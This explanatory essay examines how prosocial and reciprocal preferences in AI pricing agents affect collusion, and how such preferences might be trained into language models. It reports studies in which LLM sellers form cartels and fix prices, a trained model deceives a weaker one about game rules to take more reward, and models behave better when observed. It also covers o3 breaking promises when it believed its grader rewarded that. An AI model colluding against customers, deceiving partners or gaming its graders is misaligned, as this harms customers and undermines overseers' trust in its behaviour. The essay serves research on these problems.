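In a model that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms choose how much to make, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose two firms have the same cost per unit, and the margin, which is the price minus that cost, is 120 minus their total output. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r then earns q × (120 − q − r).

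An extra unit earns a firm its margin but lowers the price of everything both firms sell. A selfish firm ignores its rival's share of that loss. A firm with a prosocial weight of w also counts w times the rival's loss, so it produces less. If its rival produces r, its best output is (120 − (1 + w)r)/2. If both firms have the same weight, each produces 120/(3 + w).

The table also gives the customers' surplus, which is the most they would pay minus what they actually pay. Here it equals half the square of total output.

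| Prosocial weight | Output per firm | Margin | Profit per firm | Customers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 0.5 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 1,763 | 2,351 | 5,878 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

As w rises from 0 to 1, the firms together gain 400 and their customers lose 1,400. A margin of 60 is what a monopolist owning both firms would choose. Yet the firms exchange no messages and make no threats, so an investigator looking for an agreement would find nothing. (At exactly w = 1, only the total of 60 units is fixed, and one firm might make all of them.)

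A selfish competitor doesn't necessarily help the customers. If one firm is selfish and the other has a weight of 1, the prosocial firm produces nothing, because anything it sold would lower the pair's total profit. The selfish firm produces 60 units and earns 3,600, and customers still pay the monopoly margin.

Adding more firms doesn't help either if they all care about one another. Ten selfish firms would bring the margin down to 10.9, but if each gives every other firm's profit a weight of 0.5, the margin is 42.6, which is higher than with two selfish firms. At a weight of 1, the margin is 60 however many firms there are.

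The designer can fix this by counting the customers too. If each of two firms also gives the customers' surplus a weight of v, it makes 120/(3 + w − 2v) units. With w and v both at 1, the firms make 120 units in total, the price falls to cost, and total surplus reaches its maximum of 7,200. For customers to be no worse off than with selfish firms, v has to be at least half of w. But if each firm counts the customers and treats its rival as an outsider, the price falls to cost at v = 0.5, and at higher weights both firms sell at a loss. A seller also can't observe the customers' surplus directly, because it sees what people paid but not what they would have been willing to pay.

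### Inequity aversion turns one price into a range

İriş and Santos-Pinto (2012), in *Experimental Cournot Oligopoly and Inequity Aversion*, studied the same kind of market with firms that dislike unequal profits. They used Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which weights envy by α and guilt by β, and found that the single equilibrium becomes a range of equilibria.

Suppose β = 0.5, α = 1, and both firms make 35 units, so each earns 1,750. If one makes an extra unit, its profit rises to 1,764 and its rival's falls to 1,715. Guilt over the gap of 49 subtracts 24.5 from its reward, more than the 14 it gained in profit, so it is better off staying at 35. Selfish firms would increase output until each made 40.

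If both firms make 45 units, each earns 1,350. If one then cuts back by a unit, its profit rises to 1,364, but its rival's rises to 1,395. Envy subtracts the gap of 31 from its reward, leaving 1,333, so it doesn't cut back. Guilt keeps firms from expanding when output is low, and envy keeps them from cutting back when output is high. At output levels in between, each firm does best by matching its rival.

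For n firms with the same weights, the ends of the range are

highest margin = 120/(1 + n(1 − β)), and lowest margin = 120/(1 + n(1 + α)).

With two firms, β = 0.5 and α = 1, the margin can be anything from 24 to 60, so customers may do much better than with selfish firms or as badly as under a monopoly. The weights don't determine which. If β is above 0.5, two firms can get stuck at a margin above 60, even though a lower price would benefit both them and their customers.

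If even one firm is selfish, the range shrinks to a single outcome, the selfish one of 40 units each. The selfish firm gains 14 by making one more unit when both make 35, and it also gains by making one fewer when both make 45, with no guilt or envy to deter it. An inequity-averse rival matches each change until both make 40. More generally, the firm with the least guilt sets the upper limit on the margin, and the firm with the least envy sets the lower limit.

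This is also why having many firms protects customers when the firms differ. İriş and Santos-Pinto suppose that each firm's α and β are random numbers between 0 and 1. On average, the lowest of two such numbers is 1/3, and the lowest of ten is 1/11. If the lowest α and β have these values, the margin can lie between 33 and 51 with two firms, but only between 10.1 and 11.9 with ten. İriş and Santos-Pinto also cite laboratory markets in which two people sometimes colluded, while groups of four or more never did.

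If a designer gives all ten firms the same weights of β = 0.5 and α = 1, the range is much wider, from 5.7 to 20. The top is nearly twice what ten selfish firms would charge, but still well below the monopoly margin. Ten firms could sustain that margin only with a β of 0.9, because the formula averages the gaps over all rivals.

Customers can lose in another way when one of two firms has lower costs. If the firms are mildly averse to inequity, the low-cost firm produces less than it would if both were selfish, and the high-cost firm produces more. If their aversion is stronger, they settle on outputs that give them equal profits. In both cases, production shifts toward the high-cost firm.

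### Conditional concern makes collusion more stable

Selfish firms can also keep prices high if they meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other for undercutting. In the Cournot market, two colluding firms each make 30 units and earn 1,800 per round. A firm that cheats makes 45 units and earns 2,025 in that round. If its rival then stops cooperating for good, both earn 1,600 per round from then on. A firm gains nothing by cheating if it values next round's profit at least 53% as much as this round's.

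In *Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity*, İriş and Santos-Pinto (2013) modeled firms that give a rival's profit a positive weight when they expect a kind price from it and a negative weight when they expect an unkind one. They proved that this reciprocity lowers the patience needed for collusion, as long as firms see the collusive price as kind and the price after a breakdown as unkind or neutral. Cheating is less tempting because it hurts a rival the firm cares about, and a breakdown is worse because it also ends the firms' goodwill toward each other.

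Their model is about prices, but the Cournot market shows the same effect. Suppose each firm gives the other's profit a weight of 0.2 while the other colludes, and 0 after it cheats. Colluding is then worth 1,800 + 0.2 × 1,800 = 2,160 per round. The best way to cheat is to make 42 units, which is worth 2,304 in that round and 1,600 in each later round. For collusion to last, each firm now has to value the next round only about 20% as much as this one.

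If the weight stays at 0.2 whatever the rival does, the requirement is 52%, almost the same as for selfish firms. The punishment is mild because the firms still compete less hard out of concern for each other after collusion breaks down. This concern also keeps the margin at 45 without any collusion. Conditional concern is therefore awkward for a designer, because it protects members from selfish agents but also makes it easier for members to exploit outsiders.

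Reciprocity sometimes helps customers. When firms compete only once and see each other's ordinary competitive prices as unkind, they charge less than selfish firms would.

### Fine-tuned language models as sellers

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained preferences into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and then let it set prices. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, the untuned model cooperated 97% of the time as first mover and 98% of the time as second mover after the other player cooperated. People did so 30% and 31% of the time, respectively.

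Lu and colleagues estimated the weights that would best explain such choices across several games. The guilt weight was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. But GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs, so it may have been following a rule to cooperate. Describing it in the prompt as self-interested or moral did not make it respond to payoffs as those preferences would imply. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same dilemmas.

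Lu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o to make two new versions. The "rational" agent was meant to care only about its own payoff. The "moral" agent was meant to be homo moralis with κ = 0.5, so that half of its reward is what it would earn if its opponent acted as it does. They built the training data in four steps:

1. They chose four payoffs between 0 and 100 that form a Prisoner's Dilemma.
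2. They calculated the best strategy for the intended preference, assuming that opponents cooperate as often as people said they expected: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection.
3. They wrote out the calculation and the resulting strategy as a model answer.
4. They trained GPT-4o to reproduce 400 such answers for each version.

In one example, the payoffs are 90 for exploiting a cooperator, 81 for mutual cooperation, 38 for mutual defection and 34 for being exploited. A rational player moving first expects 47.16 from cooperating (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34) and 43.72 from defecting (0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38), so it cooperates. When it moves second, it always defects. In four fifths of the examples, Lu and colleagues kept only payoffs for which the intended preference leads to a different strategy from altruism or inequity aversion.

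The training partly worked. The rational agent never cooperated as second mover. The moral agent returned cooperation 89% of the time on average, but only 32% of the time in the game where cooperation paid least. Its estimated degree of morality was 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but its estimated guilt weight was 0.44, even though guilt was not part of the training data. The rational agent also fell short, because it always cooperated as first mover, even when its own stated expectations made defection the better choice.

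Some of the difference carried over to questions unlike the training data. One question was about buying a driverless car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rational agent's willingness to buy the car was 87.5 with a coworker aboard and 20 with a family member aboard, while the moral agent's was about 66 in both cases.

### The prices they charged

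In the pricing test, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 offered similar products, and customers could buy from either or from neither. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium for selfish sellers who meet once, was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.93. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of its own results and its rival's prices, along with notes it had written for itself.

One prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, which tends to favour collusion. The other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival brings more sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three 300-round runs and, in brackets, where they fall on a scale from the competitive price (0%) to the monopoly price (100%).

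| Pair of agents | Prompt favouring collusion | Prompt favouring competition |
|---|---|---|
| Two untuned | 1.838 (81%) | 1.528 (12%) |
| Two rational | 1.726 (56%) | 1.475 (0%) |
| One moral, one rational | 1.670 (43%) | 1.487 (3%) |
| Two moral | 1.639 (37%) | 1.436 (−8%) |

The untuned model, which was the most cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, charged the most under both prompts. A designer using that game to choose the safest of the three models would have picked the worst one for customers. This fits the theory, in which a guilt weight of 0.5 is enough for two firms to sustain the monopoly price even in a single round. The untuned model's estimated weight was 0.61. Its habit of cooperating with the other player may lead it to avoid undercutting a rival. But it was also prompted to seek profit, and a patient selfish seller might have charged just as much.

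The moral agents' low prices are harder to explain. A seller that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should favour the monopoly price. In the Cournot market, κ has the same effect on equilibrium output as the prosocial weight w. The same calculation for Lu and colleagues' market gives a price of about 1.71 at κ = 0.5 when sellers meet once. The moral agents charged less than that under both prompts, and less than the competitive price under one.

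Lu and colleagues regard the lowest price as consistent with a preference for behaviour that everyone could adopt. But the formula behind the training data covers only what happens if both players act alike, and it leaves out customers because they are not players.

These results don't refute the theory, because it predicts what agents with a given preference will do, and the pricing test doesn't establish that the moral agents were applying the intended preference when they set prices. Every training example was a Prisoner's Dilemma that listed both players' payoffs, whereas a seller in the pricing test saw only its own profits. The training messages also stated the moral agent's κ, while the pricing test introduced every agent as a helpful pricing assistant. The model may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes fair prices. Or it may just have become less responsive to the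 prompt, since the moral agents changed their prices less than the others, both within runs and between prompts. With three runs per pair, chance could also explain some of the smaller differences.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could make high prices more harmful to customers while keeping the sellers' profits the same, then see whether the moral agents charge less.

### What breaks up collusion between language models

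Language models can collude without any concern for one another. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer, whose only goal was to maximise their own profit, repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices without being told to collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another, and that their tendency to collude varied with the model, oversight and pressure from authority figures.

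In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether collusion without a chat channel survives when the sellers differ. In their model, it survives only if both sellers are patient enough and each is likely enough to notice when the other cheats. In the Cournot market, a selfish firm has to value next round's profit at least 53% as much as this round's to keep colluding if its rival always detects cheating, and at least 69% as much if the rival detects it only half the time.

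Their sellers were versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in a market with the same competitive price of 1.47. Patient agents were prompted to value each round's profit 95% as much as the previous round's, and impatient agents to care only about the current round. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
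| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

In one typical run with unequal data, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the better-informed agent undercut it at 1.55. Attempts to coordinate on a higher price failed because the first agent could not observe them. The language model kept its prices steady, but the Q-learners did not respond in a way that let a stable high price form. A difference in model size, by contrast, gave almost no protection against collusion. The larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one learned to follow it, though this took more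 than twice as long as with two equal models.

Collusion weakened with more than three sellers, but less than Keppo and colleagues report. Three patient sellers charged 2.00, the monopoly price for three. Four charged 1.63, and five had not settled after 1,000 rounds, when the lowest price averaged 1.51. Keppo and colleagues describe 1.51 as 3% above the competitive level, but they compare it with the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand and costs, the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31, so even the lowest price was about 15% above that.

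Differences between sellers also protected customers less with GPT-5-mini, a more capable OpenAI model from 2025. Two patient agents charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. The markup fell to 36% when the agents differed in patience and to 42% when they had unequal data. At 2.31, each seller earns only about 7% more than at the competitive price, because so many customers stop buying. These results come from only five runs per pairing, but they suggest that a market can be far from competitive even when its sellers differ.

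### Giving every seller the same preference

Concern for one another could remove both of the main protections that Keppo and colleagues found, even if sellers still differed in patience and data. Two firms with a weight of 1 choose the monopoly margin even in a market that meets only once, so they need neither future rounds nor a record of each other's prices. Weaker concern that ends when a rival is caught cheating also makes collusion easier, but by less. At a weight of 0.2, when firms detect cheating half the time, the value they must place on next round's profit to keep colluding falls from 69% to 34%. These predictions come from the Cournot market, and none of the pricing studies has tested them with language models trained to care about one another.

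Sharing a preference is not harmful in itself. In Keppo and colleagues' study, two impatient agents with the same aim charged the competitive price. When both patient GPT-5-mini agents received a simple instruction to avoid collusion, their price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. In Lu and colleagues' study, two moral agents charged less than a moral agent paired with a rational one. A shared preference is dangerous if it favours sellers, because no seller with a different preference is left to disrupt the high price.

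Sellers can end up with the same strategy without anyone choosing their preferences. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two sellers a shared set of instructions, which another language model revised after seeing how the sellers did in several markets. That model was not allowed to use the instructions to pass secret messages. After three revisions, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit, although total profit had not changed significantly. The revised instructions were to keep a stable price difference and avoid ties, and they also worked in new markets. The evidence for better coordination is one comparison with a p-value of 0.03, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

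If firms choose their own agents, competition between them may protect customers. When each firm in the Cournot market can choose a weight of 0 (selfish) or 1 (prosocial), a firm facing a prosocial rival earns 3,600 with a selfish agent and 1,800 with a prosocial one. A firm facing a selfish rival earns 1,600 with a selfish agent and nothing with a prosocial one. Both firms therefore choose selfish agents, and the margin falls to 40. Outsiders thus benefit from the same selection against concern for others that harms a group's members in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

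A supplier removes this protection if it sells competing firms the same agent and does not let them change the weights. To avoid raising prices, the supplier could set the weight between competing firms' agents to zero while keeping concern among agents of the same firm. It could also include customers in the reward, but it would need to estimate how much they lose when prices rise.

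## Training social preferences into language models

A supplier cannot simply set a prosocial weight inside a language model. The agents in Cleanup and Harvest started from random behaviour, so whatever they did for one another came from their rewards. A language model has already been trained on human writing, and then to be helpful, before it plays its first game, and it often cooperates from the start. The untuned GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues tested, for example, cooperated 97% of the time as first mover in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Further training changes this behaviour, but it can be hard to tell whether the model has acquired a preference or only learned which answers score well.

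### Rewards, examples and prompts

One method is to have the model play games and reward its answers. A program calculates the payoffs and adds any other-regarding term, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can only strengthen behavior the model already shows some of the time. Suppose cooperative answers earn an average reward of 6 and other answers earn 5, and each kind becomes more common in proportion to its reward. One round of training then raises a cooperative share of 50% to 54.5% and a share of 97% to only 97.5%, while a share of zero stays at zero.

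*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to show, in a small simulated policy, that a trait that is not part of the reward still spreads if it tends to appear in high-scoring answers and declines if it tends to appear in low-scoring ones. The trait cannot change if no answer displays it. A reward for cooperation could therefore also make a model more agreeable or more obedient, if its agreeable and obedient answers tend to be the cooperative ones.

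A model can also be trained to copy example choices, as Lu and colleagues did with their 400 worked answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared this kind of imitation with reinforcement learning on new tasks in general. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, while imitation can end up arbitrarily far from it. If this also holds for social preferences, a reward term should disturb the model's other behaviour less but also leave more of its old habits in place.

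The easiest method is to describe the preference in a prompt. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tests this with eight models in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. A player who ends the game gets three quarters of a shared pot and leaves a quarter for the other. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. If both players pass on all six turns, they get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. Selfish players who reason backwards from the end stop on the first turn in both versions. A player that expects its partner to stop next should pass on the first turn if the weight it gives its partner's points, relative to its own, is above 0.2, but on the fifth only if that weight is above 0.69.

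The prompt listed six choices that a real person had made about dividing points with someone else, gave the social value orientation calculated from them, and told the model to act accordingly. Models given more prosocial records took the pot less often, except on the last turn of the version that can end with nothing. They took it slightly more often there because passing would hurt both players. The prompts also brought the models' choices closer to people's, reducing the average error by 25% in that version and 36% in the other. But in the version that can end with nothing, a coin toss on every turn still matched people better than six of the eight models did.

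Without such a prompt, the models had no stable orientation. Reversing the order of the answer options shifted their average angle. With the options in the usual order, GPT-5.4 changed from selfish to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. The angles also didn't explain how the models played. Saponara and colleagues, who ran all the models with reasoning switched off, conclude that the prompts work because models can infer how someone with a given preference would act, which doesn't require them to have that preference. A prompt is also a weak safeguard, because whoever writes the next prompt can replace it.

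### Rewarding outcomes or rewarding a rule

A designer can reward a model for good outcomes or for following a rule. A utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, which is a prosocial weight of 1. A rule-based reward scores only the model's own moves. For example, it might subtract 3 points whenever the model defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. Such a rule isn't an other-regarding term, since it doesn't depend on the partner's payoff. This makes it easier to use, because the designer doesn't have to measure that payoff, though someone still has to define which moves count as cooperation.

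The table shows what each reward is worth per round in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, once the partner has made its first move.

| Reward | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Cooperate 3, defect 5 | Cooperate 0, defect 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | Cooperate 6, defect 5 | Cooperate 5, defect 2 |
| Rule only | Cooperate 0, defect −3 | Cooperate 0, defect 0 |
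| Own payoff plus rule | Cooperate 3, defect 2 | Cooperate 0, defect 1 |

The utilitarian reward teaches a model to cooperate even with a partner that always exploits it. The rule alone doesn't restrict how the model treats such a partner, so the model may behave as it did before training. If the reward combines the rule with the model's own payoff, and the penalty for breaking the rule is above 2, the model does best by cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. Two models with this combined reward can still get stuck in mutual defection, because defecting again after both have defected doesn't break the rule.

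Researchers have fine-tuned language-model agents with utilitarian and rule-based rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games. The significance of this transfer depends on the partners and the wording. For example, selfish agents also learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner, so that cooperation is not evidence of which reward an agent was trained on.

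Models respond to the names of the moves, so the wording matters. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, could set a small model's initial cooperation rate to roughly 75%, 50% or 25% by changing only the labels of the two actions. A model that has learned to prefer the label for cooperation will seem to apply a moral strategy in any other game that uses the same label. A better test changes the labels and includes games in which the move that used to help the partner now harms it.

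### Whether training spreads beyond the game

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) tested whether training a model on one game changes its behavior elsewhere. They rewarded a model only for its own payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it three unrelated tests: the Dictator Game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say; a test of social value orientation; and a questionnaire about narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

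The same selfish reward would have favoured cooperation against a tit-for-tat opponent, and the effects on the other tests might have been quite different. The models in Saponara and colleagues' study changed their answers on one of these tests when only the order of the options changed. Comparing a model before and after training removes this bias if it stays constant, but not if the training changed it.

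Other evidence on narrow training is mixed. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that training on narrow tasks can make a model broadly misaligned, for reasons that are still partly unresolved. In the original experiment, models trained to imitate insecure computer code gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by contrast, found that a model trained by reinforcement learning to cheat on tasks became little worse elsewhere, and describes the cheating as strategies tied to particular contexts. The contrast fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that imitation can change a model more than reinforcement learning does. But Jiao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, so the training method alone doesn't determine whether behaviour spreads.

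Prosocial training might spread in the same way. If a model's selfish reasoning tends to lead to defection, rewarding defection strengthens that reasoning, and the model then uses it elsewhere. Rewarding cooperation should likewise strengthen whatever reasoning leads to cooperation. But if a model already cooperates 97% of the time, training it to cooperate can change few of its choices, whereas training it to defect can change nearly all of them. A prosocial reward could therefore appear to spread less simply because there was less behavior for it to change.

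Concern for the partner, a habit of returning favours and obedience all lead a model to cooperate with a cooperative partner, so rewarding cooperation strengthens all three. Outside the game, they lead to different behaviour. Lu and colleagues' moral agent answered a question about driverless cars differently from their rational one and charged lower prices than the theory predicts, so the training affected behaviour outside the game, though it may not have instilled the preference they intended. A direct comparison would repeat Jiao and colleagues' experiment with the sum of payoffs as the reward, starting from a model that cooperates about half the time.

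### Ordinary training leads to defection

A model that starts out cooperative can stop cooperating if it keeps learning from its own payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games. Each model played half the time against its current self and half the time against an earlier version, and each player's reward was its own payoff.

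One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the moves renamed A and B to keep the models from just recalling what they had read about it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls. In the third, called Trust and Split, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. There are ten coins to split, each worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. The pair gets a total of 100 if the player with the losing hand leaves all the coins to the other, but only 55 if both claim all ten and get five each. Over time, each player has the winning hand equally often, so both do better if the player with the losing hand always gives way.

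Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their payoffs all started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In Trust and Split, they learned to tell each other honestly which hand they had, but both still claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that did not learn during the experiment. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began taking a growing share of the rewards. It sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, and GPT-5 nano accepted both the claim and the unequal split that followed from it. GPT-5 nano ran with low reasoning effort, so a stronger model might well have noticed the false claim.

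Language models rewarded with the sum of all players' payoffs, a prosocial weight of 1, got the highest possible reward in Trust and Split when they played one another. But they gave everything to greedily trained models when they played against them. Smaller agents trained with the same weight have the same weakness.

### Cooperation that is hard to exploit

Piche and colleagues' alternative is Advantage Alignment, a training method that takes account of how a partner responds to what it receives. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player could have expected in the same position. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t with

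A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k),

where A₁ is the agent's advantage, A₂ is its partner's, the sum runs over all earlier steps k, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. If things have recently gone better than expected for the agent, training favours actions that help the partner. If they have gone worse, it favours actions that hurt the partner.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose also that only one round has been played. If that round went 2 points better than expected for the agent, the formula gives −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If it went 2 points worse, the formula gives −3.43, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. The partner's advantage effectively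 has a weight of 0.81 in the first case and −0.81 in the second.

This is conditional concern, but it is built into the learning rule rather than the reward. The agent still tries to maximise its own payoff. It learns to return good and bad treatment because a partner that responds to incentives will then treat it well.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models learned tit-for-tat. In the game with hats, books and balls, the models achieved about 86% of the full gains from cooperation when they played one another, but one defection could make them defect permanently. In Trust and Split, they cooperated with cooperative partners and almost always defected against greedy ones. These results are averages over eight training runs per game.

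The most demanding test was to freeze one of these models and train a second by ordinary reinforcement learning to get as much reward as possible against it. The second model learned to cooperate because no other strategy brought a higher reward. As with simple Q-learners, whether ordinary training leads to defection depends on the partner.

All three games have only two players and no outsiders, so they don't test whether such reciprocity would also help sellers collude.

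### Shaping what a partner learns

An agent can also try to influence how its partner changes over a longer period. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired two copies of a small Gemma model. One, the ordinary learner, was updated after every 20-round episode to raise its own payoff. The other, the shaper, was updated only after every five episodes, based on its total payoff across them. It also received a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. The shaper could therefore learn that a sacrifice now would change what its partner did later.

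The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually cooperated less until it was exploiting the partner almost completely. In Chicken, it got its partner to swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners settled on hunting hares in nine runs out of ten, while a shaper reliably got itself and its partner to hunt the stag. Shaping can therefore give a designer some control over which equilibrium a group reaches, but it gives an attacker the same control over any agent that keeps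 learning from its encounters.

The last row of the table is the prosocial case. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation and left its other payoffs unchanged, the shaper taught its selfish partner to cooperate. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but at equilibrium the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected.

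A shaper needs to be willing to withhold cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs loses 3 by punishing a defector, while an agent with a bonus for mutual cooperation gains 1. An agent is easy to exploit if it values its partner's gains however the partner came by them, but not if it values only gains from mutual cooperation.

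Garcia Segura and colleagues used a model with about 2 billion parameters that answered with a single symbol. Larger models that can negotiate in words may be better at shaping other agents, harder to shape, or both.

### Looking at the strategy behind the score

Two agents that always cooperate earn 3 points per round, as do two that play tit-for-tat, but only the first pair is easy to exploit. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how models respond to different partners. Each model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of 30 rounds against generous opponents, which keep cooperation going, and extortionate ones, which cooperate just enough to profit from the model's cooperation. One measure is how much more often a model cooperates with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. Another is how much less often it cooperates after its partner has exploited it than after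 both have cooperated.

Three small reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more often with generous opponents, and 49 points less often after being exploited. Two instruction-tuned models, which answer without reasoning at length first, scored −3 and −7 points. One of them, a Llama model, became more cooperative after exploitation. A designer who saw only high cooperation rates might mistake such a model for a prosocial one.

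The reasoning models had a different weakness. In their written reasoning, they often worked out the value of a single round, in which defecting always scores higher, and ignored the 29 others. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total. With the reminder, the gap between how much one reasoning model cooperated with generous opponents and with extortionate ones rose from 53 points to 80. The reminder did not help an instruction-tuned model. The reasoning model became more cooperative by considering its own long-term interests, without needing any concern for its partner.

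In single-round games with strangers, the reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when the prompt told them that future partners would see their choices than when the choices were private. In private, they sometimes defected more against partners with the highest reputation score than against those one step below, which is a good way to profit from a trusting partner. An agent that cared about its partner would have no reason to behave worse in private. The instruction-tuned models changed by only 4 percentage points, but they cooperated in just 20% of these games when they had no information about reputation. Jung and colleagues call these models passively compliant, but that description doesn't fit every setting.

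### Caring about the partner or pleasing the grader

If models cooperate more when they are observed, they may also cooperate more during training, where an automated grader scores their answers. A model rewarded for its partner's payoff can earn that reward because it has come to value the payoff or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Both kinds of model cooperate as long as the grader rewards cooperation, so the reward cannot favour one over the other.

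Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the second implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that follows its developers should keep the promise more often after training on the first set, and one that follows its grader should keep it more often after training on the second.

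They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so its honesty depended much less on what it thought the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the programming style they thought the grader preferred, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

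These findings make a learned tendency to please graders a serious rival explanation for trained cooperation, but they don't establish it. The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, and none of the tests was a social dilemma. A model fine-tuned briefly on one game may have had too little training to learn about graders, and may only have picked up a habit of cooperating.

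More varied training could make the problem worse. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to win out over behaviours that earn reward without any thought of it, even if such reasoning is rare at first. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, likewise predict that more variety, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Neither result is specifically about social rewards. But a designer who wants concern for others to carry over to new situations would probably train on many games. Working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them, while concern for a partner helps only where there is a partner and the reward counts its payoff. If such games are a small part of the training, reward-seeking has the advantage.

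Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether a social reward has made a model care about its partner. After prosocial training, one copy of the model would learn from documents that graders reward the pair's total payoff, and another copy would learn that they reward only the model's own. In each case, the documents would say that the developers want the opposite. If cooperation rises and falls with the graders' supposed wishes, the training has not produced concern for the partner. Stating those wishes in a prompt would be less reliable, because some models recognise the contrast as a test and answer accordingly.

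The same doubt applies to the broad shift that Jiao and colleagues found. Training on selfish play may have changed what the model values. Or it may have taught the model that its graders favor selfish answers, which it then gave on the other tests too. A model that had learned that its graders favor generous answers would be generous on every test its designer gave it, but could turn selfish once it inferred that only its own profit counted.

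## Groups of language-model agents

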